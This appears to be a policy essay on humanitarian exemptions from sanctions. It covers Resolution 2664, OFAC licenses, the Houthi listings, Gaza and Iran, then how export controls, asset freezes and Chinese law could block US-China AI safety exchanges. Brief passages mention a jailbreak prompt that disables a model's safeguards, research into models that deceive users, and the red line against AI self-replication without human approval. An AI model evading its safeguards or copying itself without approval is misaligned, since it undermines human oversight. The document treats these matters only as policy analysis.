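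Supporters of the exemption reply that habits take time to change. One aid organisation made this point about Somalia at the June 2024 roundtable that produced the Norwegian figures. If banks again took more than a decade to adapt, the full effect of Resolution 2664 would not appear until the mid-2030s. That comparison may be too pessimistic, because the Somali exemption was narrower and had to be renewed regularly. Still, a drafter should not count on banks to adapt to a new exemption during the crisis that makes it necessary.

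### Guidance, guarantees and working groups

Official guidance is the cheapest remedy, and it should mainly reduce the cost of checking. By November 2024, six UN sanctions committees had issued notices on how to apply the exemption, according to Debarre. The 1267 committee, whose regime had worried governments most and affected the most people in need, was not among them, nor were the committees for Yemen and Sudan.

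In February 2023, OFAC went further and confirmed that American banks may hold accounts and process transfers for work that its general licenses authorise, and that foreign banks do not risk American sanctions by handling such payments. It also repeated a 2014 policy that incidental benefits in dangerous and unstable places are "not a focus for OFAC sanctions enforcement". But OFAC did not define which payments are "ordinarily incident and necessary" to an NGO's work, and it said the guidance lacks the force of law.

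The Charity & Security Network considers such guidance nearly worthless to banks for that reason. This seems too harsh, because the general licenses are law and protect a bank that stays within them regardless of the guidance. The Yemeni example also suggests that a clear explanation can sometimes get a payment released. The criticism applies to borderline cases, where the bank has to guess whether a payment qualifies and no official has promised to forgive an honest mistake.

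Comfort letters and safe harbors address that risk. In a comfort letter, an authority assures a bank that it won't pursue the bank over certain payments. A safe harbor is a rule that protects any bank that follows stated steps, such as confirming that a charity takes part in a UN plan and keeping a record that it did so. Debarre recommends both, along with reduced penalties for banks that break sanctions by accident. She gives no example of a government that has tried them on a large scale, so the case for them rests more on reasoning than on evidence that they work.

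A safe harbor looks like a better tool for a standing exemption than comfort letters. If banks insist on a letter for each project, an official has to act before the money moves, which brings back case-by-case approval. With a safe harbor, the bank knows in advance what it has to do. However, a government can only waive its own penalties, so a London bank that handles dollars would still worry about US penalties. Nor can any government protect a bank from bad publicity.

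Working groups bring governments, banks and charities together to sort out such problems. Debarre counted active groups in Britain, the United States, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and others were forming in Switzerland and Germany. Participants say the groups allow practical discussion, which is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured whether they lead to more payments going through. The groups have typically not included insurers, shipping companies and other suppliers, although aid convoys depend on them.

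Spencer and Alderson present Nigeria's working group as a model because it operates in a country where aid is delivered. At its first meeting, in May 2024, the group listed problems that officials in a donor capital might never hear about, such as sudden account closures, high charges and regions with few bank branches. Such a group can find out why a payment failed, but it has no power to make a bank send the next one.

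Belgium compels banks by giving organisations a legal right to a bank account. That right would have helped the Syrian peacebuilders, though a bank that has to open an account can probably still delay a transfer to a dangerous area.

Governments can also use money to encourage banks to rely on the exemption. Debarre suggests that donors cover the cost of complying with sanctions and that states consider financial incentives for banks that carry humanitarian payments. In the invented example above, the bank lost 105 dollars because of the three-hour check. A donor that added 120 dollars for compliance work, about a quarter of one percent of the transfer, would turn this loss into a profit of 15 dollars, but that would not persuade a bank that mainly fears news coverage linking it to terrorists.

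## How the exemptions fared in crises since 2022

In the main sanctions crises since Resolution 2664, aid groups had legal protection from the first day wherever a government had already written an exemption. Where no exemption existed, they waited between five weeks and four and a half months for it. But legal protection did not determine how much aid arrived. In northern Yemen, large organisations left while the American licenses protecting them were still in force.

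### The Houthis in 2021: licenses without notice

The Houthis, formally Ansar Allah, are an armed movement that has controlled most of northern Yemen since 2015. *When Security Meets Survival* (Sritharan, Lundgren and Nayak, 2025) puts the share of Yemenis living in their territory at 70 to 80%. The United States has listed the group three times. The first listing predates Resolution 2664, so it shows how a government handled such a crisis without a standing exemption.

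In January 2021 the first Trump administration announced that it would list the Houthis both as "global terrorists", which brings financial sanctions, and as a Foreign Terrorist Organization, which also brings in criminal law. Devex's *NGOs fear Houthi terrorist designation could throttle Yemen aid* reported that humanitarian groups thought it virtually impossible to work in northern Yemen without dealing with the Houthis. ACAPS's *US terrorist designation of Ansar Allah* (2021), a risk alert from an analysis group that serves the aid sector, warned on 14 January that buying fuel or paying salaries would probably break the law. It added that earlier terrorist-organization listings had covered only groups that held comparatively little territory.

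The listings took effect on 19 January, and OFAC issued four licenses the same day. OFAC's *Publication of Global Terrorism Sanctions Regulations and Foreign Terrorist Organization Sanctions Regulations* (2024) reprints the licenses, which covered US government business, the UN and the Red Cross, NGO work, and exports of food and medicine, but not commercial fuel. The NGO license allowed payment of taxes, fees and import duties, so an American charity could have paid the 40-dollar road toll. Much of that license's wording reappears in the standing licenses of December 2022.

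Six days later, under the new Biden administration, OFAC added a fifth license that permitted all transactions with the Houthis until 26 February. It left little of the ban in force except the freeze on money banks had already blocked. The State Department withdrew both listings on 16 February, and OFAC revoked the licenses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Yemen* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, President Biden was concerned about harm to aid and ceasefire talks.

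Aid groups therefore had licenses from the day the ban began, but no time to read them beforehand. Sritharan and her colleagues find that donors promised more aid to Houthi areas in 2021 than in 2020 but paid far less than they promised. The researchers think the listing likely caused the gap. Four weeks of sanctions seem a weak explanation for a whole year's shortfall. Payments also fell short in the areas held by Yemen's recognised government, though by less.

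### Thirty days to prepare

The Biden administration listed the Houthis again in January 2024, after they attacked ships in the Red Sea. This time it used only the "global terrorist" category, so the criminal law on supporting terrorist organisations did not apply. OFAC's standing licenses already applied to that sanctions program, so NGOs and UN agencies were protected without any new text.

The administration also delayed the listing by thirty days, until 16 February. OFAC published five further licenses with the announcement, to take effect on the same date, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. These mainly covered ordinary commerce, which the standing licenses largely left out: commercial food and medicine, fuel, ports and airports, telecommunications, and money that families send home. Yemen imports more than two-thirds of its food and about 90% of its medicine, according to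 UN figures cited by the Congressional Research Service, so aid convoys could not have made up for a halt in commercial shipping. One license, dated 17 January, let traders pay taxes, fees and import duties to the Houthis but ruled out other transfers to them.

Officials used the month to explain the rules. The U.S. Treasury's *Under Secretary Brian Nelson’s Roundtable with Humanitarian Groups on Ansrallah (“Houthis”) Designation* (2024) records a meeting on 25 January with NGOs, international organisations and groups that carry out American-funded projects. Debarre cites an aid representative who considered the thirty days critical for charities and companies to adjust. But the delay also gave the Houthis a month to move any money within American reach. UN officials reported that aid organisations still feared for commercial imports of essential goods.

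### The terrorist-organization listing of 2025

On 4 March 2025 the second Trump administration restored the Foreign Terrorist Organization listing. OFAC kept its standing licenses for NGOs, international organisations, and personal supplies of food and medicine, and it adapted three of the Yemen licenses to the new listing. It cut back three others:

- Under OFAC's *Authorizing the Offloading of Refined Petroleum Products in Yemen Involving Ansarallah*, ships could unload fuel only until 4 April, and only if they had taken it on board before 5 March.
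- The license for ports and airports no longer covered refined fuel.
- The telecommunications license no longer covered calls and data to or from Yemen, only traffic inside the country.

OFAC also withdrew its guidance on aid and essential goods for Yemen, so aid groups lost an official explanation just as the rules changed.

The fuel restriction was deliberate. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Sanctions Captains, a Vessel, and Networks Supporting Houthis* (2026) reports that in January 2026 OFAC sanctioned five ship captains whose vessels had delivered petroleum products to Houthi ports. The US government argued that the Houthis earn over $2 billion a year from illicit oil sales and charge Yemenis exorbitant prices. That is a serious reason to stop the trade, but clinics and water pumps often run on diesel, and an aid group with a valid license may now have to buy it from traders whose supply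 violates US sanctions.

Sritharan and colleagues interviewed aid officials, donors and sanctions lawyers, who described serious disruption. Aid groups moved their purchasing to the south, which cost more and slowed deliveries. A Swedish official said that after the listing "eleven very large international organizations" closed in the north and moved south "from one day to the next". The researchers conclude that the exemptions were too narrow and too unclear to reassure banks or NGOs. The criticism that they were too narrow applies more to fuel and telecommunications than to NGO work, where the license covers six broad kinds of activity. It is easier to accept that they were unclear, because the rules had changed four times in four years.

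It is hard to say how many of the eleven organisations left because of the listing. In February 2025, before it took effect, the UN paused its work in Sa'ada, a northern governorate, because the Houthis had detained UN staff. Around the same time, the World Food Programme suspended malnutrition prevention in Houthi areas for lack of money. The United States had also ordered many aid projects to stop work. According to the Yemen Protection Cluster's *Stop Work Order and Its Impact on Life-Saving Protection Activities in Yemen*, that order froze more than $24 million and affected 75 projects, and 18 of the 38 organisations surveyed said it affected them directly.

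Sritharan and her colleagues compared more than 100 countries and found that development aid tended to rise after the United States listed a local group as terrorist, apparently because donors wanted to stabilize the country. Changes in humanitarian aid were smaller and less consistent. The researchers attribute the different result in Yemen to the cycle of listing, reversal and relisting. ACAPS's point about territory may matter as much, because an aid group can avoid a militia that holds a few districts but not one that governs most of the population.

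### Criminal law and grant conditions

The 2025 listing also brought back the risk of prosecution for material support, which OFAC's licenses do not clearly remove. US law makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a Foreign Terrorist Organization. According to the Congressional Research Service, the definition excludes medicine and religious materials but includes money, financial services and training. The law can also apply to foreigners acting abroad.

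Suppose an American charity runs the flour convoy in northern Yemen. The NGO license permits the toll because it is a fee, but the criminal statute counts cash as support and has no exception for fees. OFAC warns that its licenses do not excuse anyone from other laws, and the Justice Department, not the Treasury, decides whom to prosecute. A prosecution over a payment that the Treasury had licensed seems unlikely, but a lawyer can't promise a charity or its bank that there will never be one. *Resolution 2664 (2022) and Counterterrorism Measures* (Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh, 2024) finds a similar doubt at the UN about whether the exemption limits the Council's orders to criminalise support for terrorism.

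President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which began the relisting, also required officials to review USAID's partners in Yemen. They were to end funding "as appropriate" for any that had paid the Houthis, or had criticised efforts against the Houthis without sufficiently documenting Houthi abuses. A charity could therefore lose its grant for paying a fee that OFAC had licensed. The administration had announced no results of the review by 12 March 2025, so it is uncertain whether any group lost money this way. The threat alone could persuade a charity to stay out of districts where it would have to pay.

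### Gaza: exemptions that arrived after the crisis

Hamas had governed Gaza for sixteen years when it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and charities there faced the same difficulty with taxes and utility bills as charities in Kabul. Hamas was under American, British and European sanctions but not a Security Council asset freeze, so Resolution 2664 did not help them.

When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the American sanctions program already included OFAC's standing humanitarian licenses, so there was no gap in coverage. Britain had no equivalent exemption in its counterterrorism sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) issued a general license for humanitarian work in Israel, the Palestinian territories and Lebanon on 14 November, 38 days after the attack, as Debarre records. The EU exemption for the terrorism list took effect on 21 February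 2024, 137 days after the attack.

Counting from October understates the delays, because charities had worked in Gaza under Hamas since 2007 without this protection. The war may not have prompted the European exemption. The Council of the European Union gave consistency with other sanctions and timely aid as the reasons for its decision, which did not mention Gaza. Ministers had been extending the exemption from regime to regime all year, and might have extended it to the terrorism list next even without the war.

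Britain was quicker three years later. On 24 November 2026 it froze the assets of the whole Houthi movement after renewed fighting in Yemen and attacks on Saudi Arabia. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK steps up response to renewed Houthi aggression*, the existing humanitarian exception in the Yemen sanctions continued to apply. The same day, OFSI (2026) issued a general license for "humanitarian and civilian support activities".

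The British arrangement may not cover some payments to Houthi-run ministries. The government listed the movement under its Yemen regulations, and OFSI issued the license under the same regulations, but the government listed four senior Houthi figures under separate human rights regulations. One of them, Abdulkarim al-Houthi, has run the interior ministry since 2019. A British charity that pays that ministry a permit fee might be making funds available to him, and neither the Yemen exception nor a license under the Yemen regulations would clearly cover that. If neither did, the charity would need another exception or license. The EU tried to avoid this two-tier problem in March 2023.

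### Iran: an exemption from a disputed freeze

Resolution 2664 applies its humanitarian exemption to future asset freezes by default, and the UN sanctions on Iran were the first real test of that default. If Britain is right that the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, they restored an asset freeze that the Council first imposed in 2006.

Resolution 2664 covers both existing and future freezes, so by its wording the exemption applied to the restored Iran freeze at once. A lawyer could argue that the freeze came back without an exemption. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal in July 2015, provided that restored sanctions would apply as they had before that resolution, and at that time the Council had no general exemption for aid. The argument looks weak, since Resolution 2664 is the later decision and prevails over earlier ones where they conflict. Nobody could make the argument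 if the drafters had written "imposed, renewed or restored" instead of "imposed or renewed".

States disagreed about whether the exemption applied because they disagreed about whether there was an asset freeze. The dispute makes little difference under UN law to a UN agency that pays a tax in Tehran, because the exemption covers the payment if Britain is right that there is a freeze, and no exemption is needed if Russia and China are right that there isn't.

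The dispute matters more to those outside the exemption. In Britain's view, a privately funded charity outside any UN plan violates the freeze, while Russia sees nothing wrong in what it does. Equipment covered by the other restored sanctions may need approval from the Iran committee, which decides by consensus, and two of its permanent members consider the sanctions over. The UN exemption also does not affect the American embargo on Iran.

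### Permission, money and access

A charity needs funding and access as well as permission, and it can lose either while the exemption remains unchanged. Humanitarian funding fell by about 30%, from $47 billion in 2023 to $33 billion in 2025. Juliette Parker, director of the aid research network ALNAP, gave these figures at a UN event in June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Evidence in an Era of Change* (2026), an automatic transcript. The decline began before President Trump returned to office, with 13 of the 20 largest donors already cutting funding in 2024. In 2025 the United States cut its funding by 55% and Germany by 36%, and together they accounted for about 90% of the money lost.

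The funding cuts make the exemptions harder to assess, but they do not show that the exemptions failed, because no sanctions exemption could have prevented them. A clinic in Somalia that closed in 2025, for example, may have lost its grant even though every payment it made was lawful.

Parker said that among the 20 largest aid recipients, only Palestine and Myanmar received more money in 2025 than the year before, while Yemen lost close to half its funding. In Gaza, the main obstacle was Israel's restrictions on the entry of aid, which an exemption from an asset freeze cannot lift. James Darcy, an independent evaluator who spoke at the same event, had reviewed a decade of evaluations of aid operations. He found the aid system remarkably good at preventing famine and epidemics when it had both proper funding and secure access, and he gave Gaza as the most striking recent example of how far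 results depend on governments.

Aid agencies also lacked access in Yemen. The Sana'a Center's *Food Security Expected to Worsen* reports that the Houthis' detentions of aid workers led many organisations to change how they operate. The UN coordinator's office moved to Aden in the south, and the World Food Programme paused its work in the north. Action Against Hunger's *Designation of Houthis as a Foreign Terrorist Organization* had warned that the US listing could delay imports and raise prices. By late 2025, any such effect would have been hard to separate from the effects of the detentions and the funding shortfall.

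Funding cuts can also remove an NGO's legal cover, because Resolution 2664 ties its status to public funding and UN plans. An NGO that loses its last government grant may lose its cover even if private donors keep its clinic open. It could still qualify as another organisation's partner, but the larger organisations are shrinking as well. UN appeals have also asked for less money each year since 2023 and now give priority to 87 million people, leaving out another 152 million. An NGO whose project drops out of a plan may lose its cover as a result. Cover under the American license does not depend on public funding or UN plans in this way.

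### What a better text could have prevented

| Event | Exemption in force beforehand | What the government or Council did | Gap in legal cover | What followed for aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US listings of the Houthis, January 2021 | No standing NGO license | Issued licenses on the day, then withdrew the listings after four weeks | None, but no notice | NGOs feared severe disruption; payments to the north lagged |
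| US listing of the Houthis, January 2024 | Standing licenses | Kept them and added five, with thirty days' notice | None | Aid groups welcomed the notice but worried about commercial imports |
| US terrorist-organization listing, March 2025 | Standing licenses and the Yemen licenses | Kept the standing licenses; narrowed fuel, port and telecommunications licenses | None for most NGO work; fuel imports lost cover after 4 April 2025 | Eleven large organisations left the north, amid funding cuts and detentions |
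| Gaza, US sanctions | Standing licenses | Kept them | None | Israel restricted the entry of aid |
| Gaza, UK sanctions | None in the counterterrorism regime | Issued a license on 14 November 2023 | 38 days from the attack | As above |
| Gaza, EU terrorism list | None | Added an exemption for twelve months | 137 days from the attack | As above |
| UN sanctions on Iran, September 2025 | Resolution 2664's default | Restored the freeze, which Russia and China dispute | None, on the better reading | States still disagree about whether there is a freeze |
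| UK listing of the Houthis, November 2026 | Exception in the Yemen regime | Kept it and added a license the same day | None for the group; possible for four officials | Too recent to judge |

The British and European delays over Gaza were the easiest to avoid. A default like paragraph 4, written into national law and extended to terrorism lists, would have covered aid in advance. The same default could protect payments to ministries run by the four Houthi officials if it applied to aid work under every sanctions regime, regardless of which regulations a minister had used.

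Better wording could also address criminal liability, but only a legislature could enact it. OFAC can license a toll under its own sanctions, but it cannot amend the material support statute. Congress could provide that a payment within a humanitarian license is not a crime and that the government may not end a grant because of such a payment. Basing a charity's status on official recognition, as the EU partly does, would keep the charity covered after its last public grant ran out.

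The administration restricted fuel deliberately, using its power to narrow its own licenses to cut the Houthis' income. A clearer license would not have stopped it. A statute might have, though Congress could well have made the same choice about a group that was attacking American ships. No change to another government's sanctions law would have obliged the Houthis to release the aid workers they were detaining.

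## Which rules could cut off AI safety exchanges

A Security Council exemption for AI safety modeled on Resolution 2664 would have no asset freeze between the United States and China to lift, because each country can veto UN sanctions on its own laboratories. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions.

A standing exemption for AI safety exchanges might help with North Korea. In Resolution 2321 of 2016, the Security Council ordered states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people sponsored by the North Korean government, except for medical exchanges. The sanctions committee can approve projects in the most sensitive fields. In other fields, a state can go ahead if it judges the work harmless and notifies the committee first. Resolution 2664 doesn't loosen this rule, because it covers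 only asset freezes.

Between the United States and China, the restrictions that matter come from national law.

### Financial sanctions

An American asset freeze on a Chinese AI laboratory is now a real possibility. On 1 December 2026, China's commerce ministry complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups and investment entities over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*, a report in the Chinese-language American newspaper 世界新聞網. The ministry said the allegation had no factual basis.

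If those sanctions include an asset freeze, as Treasury listings usually do, they would rule out most joint work with the companies. American freezes generally prohibit both providing services to the target and receiving services from it, so an American institute might break the law even by accepting free help with a test from a laboratory under a freeze.

Talking is safer because Congress has barred the president from using his emergency economic powers to regulate personal communication. He also can't use them to regulate trade in "information or informational materials", such as books and articles, unless certain export controls apply to them. OFAC reads this second exemption as covering finished works, so an engineer can send the frozen laboratory a published paper, but writing a new one with its staff is riskier.

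In 2004, after publishers sued, OFAC issued general licenses for ordinary publishing work with authors in Cuba, Iran and Sudan, including editing and co-writing. A similar license could protect joint safety papers, although OFAC could revoke it at any time.

### The Entity List and export licensing

The US Commerce Department controls exports under separate regulations, which OFAC's licenses do not override. These regulations cover software and technical information as well as goods, so an email or a conversation can be an export. If a company in California shows unpublished source code to a Chinese employee who is not a permanent resident, the regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". Whether the company needs a license depends on the code, the country and who will receive it.

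The recipient matters most when it is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies that exporters may not supply without a license. For many of these bodies, the requirement covers everything subject to US export regulations, including ordinary office software. Exporters generally cannot use license exceptions, the standing permissions in export law, to supply a listed body.

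Unlike an asset freeze, the Entity List allows an American to pay a laboratory 40 dollars, but it may stop her from telling the laboratory's engineers how to repair a model.

Two exclusions keep much of science outside these controls:

- **Published information.** The regulations do not apply to most information and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, for example from a journal, an open website or a public conference. Some encryption code is an exception.
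- **Fundamental research.** They also do not apply to information that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so for commercial or national security reasons. Researchers can therefore discuss such results before publication.

The exclusion for fundamental research covers what a project produces, but not the unpublished material that goes into it. If a university and a Chinese institute study how an unreleased American model deceives its users, they can share the findings they mean to publish, but the company that owns the model still has to check whether it needs a license to hand over a copy.

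These exclusions are a poor fit for safety work on the greatest dangers. Testers may keep questions about growing a pathogen secret to prevent misuse, but they then lose the protection that publication would have given.

Restrictions on computing power could also obstruct exchanges. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* describes the rules as meant to stop Chinese companies from renting high-end AI chips in third countries. If two institutes chose a data centre in Singapore as neutral ground for a joint test, a lawyer would now have to check whether the Chinese testers were allowed to log in.

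Visa rules can keep researchers from attending an exchange in person, as a 2020 US proclamation does for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to military-linked institutions. Funding rules can stop a project that is otherwise legal. Since 2011, for example, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special clearance.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

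The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit research institute that develops large AI models. In March 2024 it hosted a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together leading Chinese and Western scientists. The participants, who included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

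A year later, in March 2025, the Commerce Department put the academy on the Entity List over alleged support for China's military modernisation. The academy called the decision baseless. The listing requires a license for everything subject to the export regulations, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. Below is roughly how the listing affects the activities that an American safety researcher might plan with the academy.

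| Activity | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speak at the academy's public conference about a published paper | No | The information is public |
| Pay the conference's registration fee | No | The Entity List does not freeze assets |
| Post test software on an open website, where the academy downloads it | No | The software is public |
| Test a model that the academy has released | No | Nothing goes to the academy |
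| Discuss results of joint research that both sides intend to publish | No | Fundamental research |
| Send a private report on how to repair a weakness | Probably | Unpublished technical information |
| Hand over an unreleased model or a confidential set of test questions | Probably | Unpublished software or information |
| Lend the academy a computer | Yes | The regulations cover goods of every kind |

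The listing still allowed another meeting like the one in 2024. In June 2025, less than three months after the listing, Bengio and Richard Sutton, two leading AI scientists who work in Canada, spoke at the academy's annual conference.

The private repair report is the hardest case. Suppose American engineers find a prompt that disables their model's safeguards and also works on the academy's model. They could post the prompt and the fix online without a license, but attackers could read them too. Sending both privately to the academy would be safer for everyone but would probably require a license. A 1995 executive order gives agencies up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, and here they would start from a presumption of denial. The engineers could argue that they intend to publish once the academy has repaired its model, which might qualify the report as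 fundamental research, but a company lawyer may not want to test that argument when the flaw has only just been found.

Export law already has an exemption for a similar problem in computer security. A 2021 rule exempts "vulnerability disclosure", which covers telling the people responsible for a system about a flaw so that they can fix it, from certain controls on technology for hacking tools. The exemption lifts only those controls. The information is still subject to the export regulations, so an engineer needs a license to send it to a body on the Entity List.

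Over-compliance can block exchanges that the law allows. In May 2019, soon after the Commerce Department listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, the engineering association IEEE barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals, although such peer review was still lawful. IEEE reversed the decision within about two weeks, after the department clarified the rules.

### China's own rules

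An American exemption would not be enough on its own, because China also controls what its laboratories may send abroad. Since 2020 it has required licenses to export some AI technologies, including certain speech and personalised recommendation technologies. Gulf News reports that Beijing has now proposed export controls on AI tools that are trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking. These are among the systems foreign safety testers would most want to examine.

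Data rules could stop test results, as well as the model, from being shared abroad. A company needs a security assessment by China's internet regulator before it sends "important data" abroad. In March 2024 the regulator exempted data generated in academic cooperation, among other activities, if it contains neither personal information nor important data. By default, companies need not treat data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have told them so or announced it publicly. This standing exemption probably covers many joint studies, but officials could remove this protection for a particular field by declaring test results on hacking or pathogens important.

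The third set of rules punishes people for obeying foreign sanctions. Under a 2021 law, China can freeze the assets of foreigners who take part in measures it considers discriminatory, and organisations in China may not help carry them out. On 30 November 2026 the US government warned American companies about six Chinese decrees issued since April, according to Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning*. The Egyptian report *اتهامات لا أساس لها.. الصين ترد على تحذيرات أمريكية*, from El Balad, adds that in Washington's view the decrees widened Beijing's powers to punish companies for complying with American law and restricted transfers of technology and capital. China's commerce ministry calls its measures defensive.

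These rules could expose an American company with an office in Shanghai to penalties in both countries. The company risks an American penalty if it sends the academy a repair report without a license. It might also face a Chinese penalty for refusing to send the report and citing the Entity List, although it is uncertain whether Chinese officials would punish that kind of refusal. An American exemption for safety reports would remove this conflict, because the company would no longer have a legal reason to refuse.

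### Talks that governments suspended

Governments can also stop an exchange that no law forbids. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. On 17 July 2024, China suspended talks on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The two countries had held the first round of those talks eight months earlier.

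No exemption would have kept these talks going, because an exemption can permit talks but cannot make a government attend them. American diplomats broke no law by discussing nuclear weapons with Chinese diplomats. The talks ended because the Chinese side stopped attending.

Some of the suspended contacts later resumed. Climate talks restarted after about three months, and military talks after the two presidents met in November 2023. The military forums that China cancelled in 2022 included one on dangerous encounters at sea, whose working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). President Xi Jinping has also praised cooperation between the two countries on drugs and on returning migrants, both of which his government once suspended. Such channels seem useful enough to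 restore but also convenient to suspend, since suspending them signals anger without much harm to trade.

Scientists have sometimes kept meeting when official talks stopped. In September 2024, two months after China suspended the arms-control talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety held its next meeting in Venice, again with Chinese and Western researchers. During a political suspension, a legal exemption could matter most for unofficial exchanges like this one, because the participants may still want to meet and have no government to clear their work. It would protect them less well in China, where researchers at state-backed institutes can hardly ignore a signal from Beijing to stop.

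### The AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and no second round followed. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

The new AI dialogue between China and the US is part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September, during the eighth round. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session.

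After the presidents met in Washington later that month, both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match closely, although the White House used Trump's preferred term "super intelligence". The Chinese government wrote that the next exchange would be in November, while the White House wrote "by November 2026".

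Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but neither government's public statements settled who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

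Chinese negotiators seem to have seen the same gaps. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November session to discuss which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side fails to report. It described a shared definition of "major risk" as a precondition for everything else. Bessent's hopes for November included an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release.

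The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rules on remote access to chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention the dialogue or the channel. Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this.

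The next session was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. By early December, neither government appears to have confirmed that the session took place or that the incident channel was working. The September session is therefore the only one either side has clearly reported.

Linking AI to the trade talks has advantages. Two senior officials who meet regularly lead the AI dialogue, and it has stayed on the agenda through a serious dispute over chips. But the dialogue may also become leverage in the trade talks. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the negotiations broke down, either government could stop the AI talks too.

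### Which rule stops which exchange

The likeliest obstacle depends on what people want to exchange.

| Exchange | Most likely obstacle | What usually remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings between officials | Political suspension | Unofficial meetings of scientists |
| Meetings between researchers | Visas, or an asset freeze on the host | Public conferences and calls about published work |
| Incident warnings between companies | Export licensing, if the recipient is on the Entity List | A short warning without technical detail |
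| Incident warnings between governments | Political suspension | Warnings between companies, within export law |
| Shared test methods | Export licensing of unpublished methods; Chinese data rules | Open papers and software |
| Joint testing of models | Export licensing on both sides, or an asset freeze | Separate tests of openly released models |

A company can avoid the licensing problem by warning its own government, which is not an export, and letting officials pass the warning on through the incident channel. The warning then depends on two bureaucracies and on a channel that either government can close. A direct call is faster but needs legal protection. An exemption for company warnings would be most valuable when the official channel is closed.

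Several leading Chinese laboratories publish their models for anyone to download, so outsiders can do some testing without the developer's cooperation. The US government's AI testing centre, for example, did not need DeepSeek's help to evaluate the company's models, and published its evaluation in September 2025. But testers working alone cannot ask the developer how it trained a model or examine one it has not yet released.

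Joint testing of an unreleased model needs the most legal protection. An American company would need to be free to share its test questions and computers, and a Chinese laboratory would need permission to provide the model and send the results abroad. If the United States alone adopted an exemption, the American testers could lawfully send their questions, but the Chinese laboratory might still need approval to send back the answers.

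## Drafting a standing exemption for AI safety exchanges

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a standing exemption that would keep AI safety exchanges between rival states legal, although one may exist in a journal or a government file. The closest idea is in an article on Lawfare, a website about national security law. According to the article, American AI companies risk breaking export law when they test whether their own models could help someone build a biological weapon, even if they test in good faith and entirely within the United States. The proposed remedy is for the executive branch to clarify how existing rules can accommodate these tests and to amend the rules where necessary. This would help American companies test their own models, but it wouldn't let them warn competitors in China.

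The design below therefore applies the humanitarian model in a way no government or court has tried. It has a partial precedent in American export law, which since 2020 has let companies share some technology with organizations on the Entity List when they develop technical standards together.

### The export rule for standards work

A technical standard is a published specification that lets, for example, one company's phone work on another company's network. Competitors write these standards together in committees. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, an American engineer who explained an unpublished design at a committee meeting might have been exporting technology to Huawei without a license. *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that American firms cut back or gave up their standards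 work out of caution.

Six days after the listing, the department issued a temporary license that covered work on 5G mobile standards. But the following month, more than two dozen American standards groups asked the department to make clear that their work was exempt (Hill, 2019, *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions*).

The US Department of Commerce wrote a lasting rule in June 2020 because its listing of Huawei was hurting American companies. The department said it wanted those companies to keep contributing to standards despite Huawei's "pervasive participation" in the organisations that write them. The rule then needed two major revisions, which the department recounts in the Federal Register (2024).

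| Version | Who could receive the technology | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Other listed bodies sat on the same committees, and companies found the definitions unclear |
| September 2022 | Any body listed under the main Entity List provision | The department had listed over 400 more bodies under other provisions since June 2020 |
| July 2024 | Anyone whom the export rules restrict by name or by use | The rule still covers only less sensitive technology and work on published standards |

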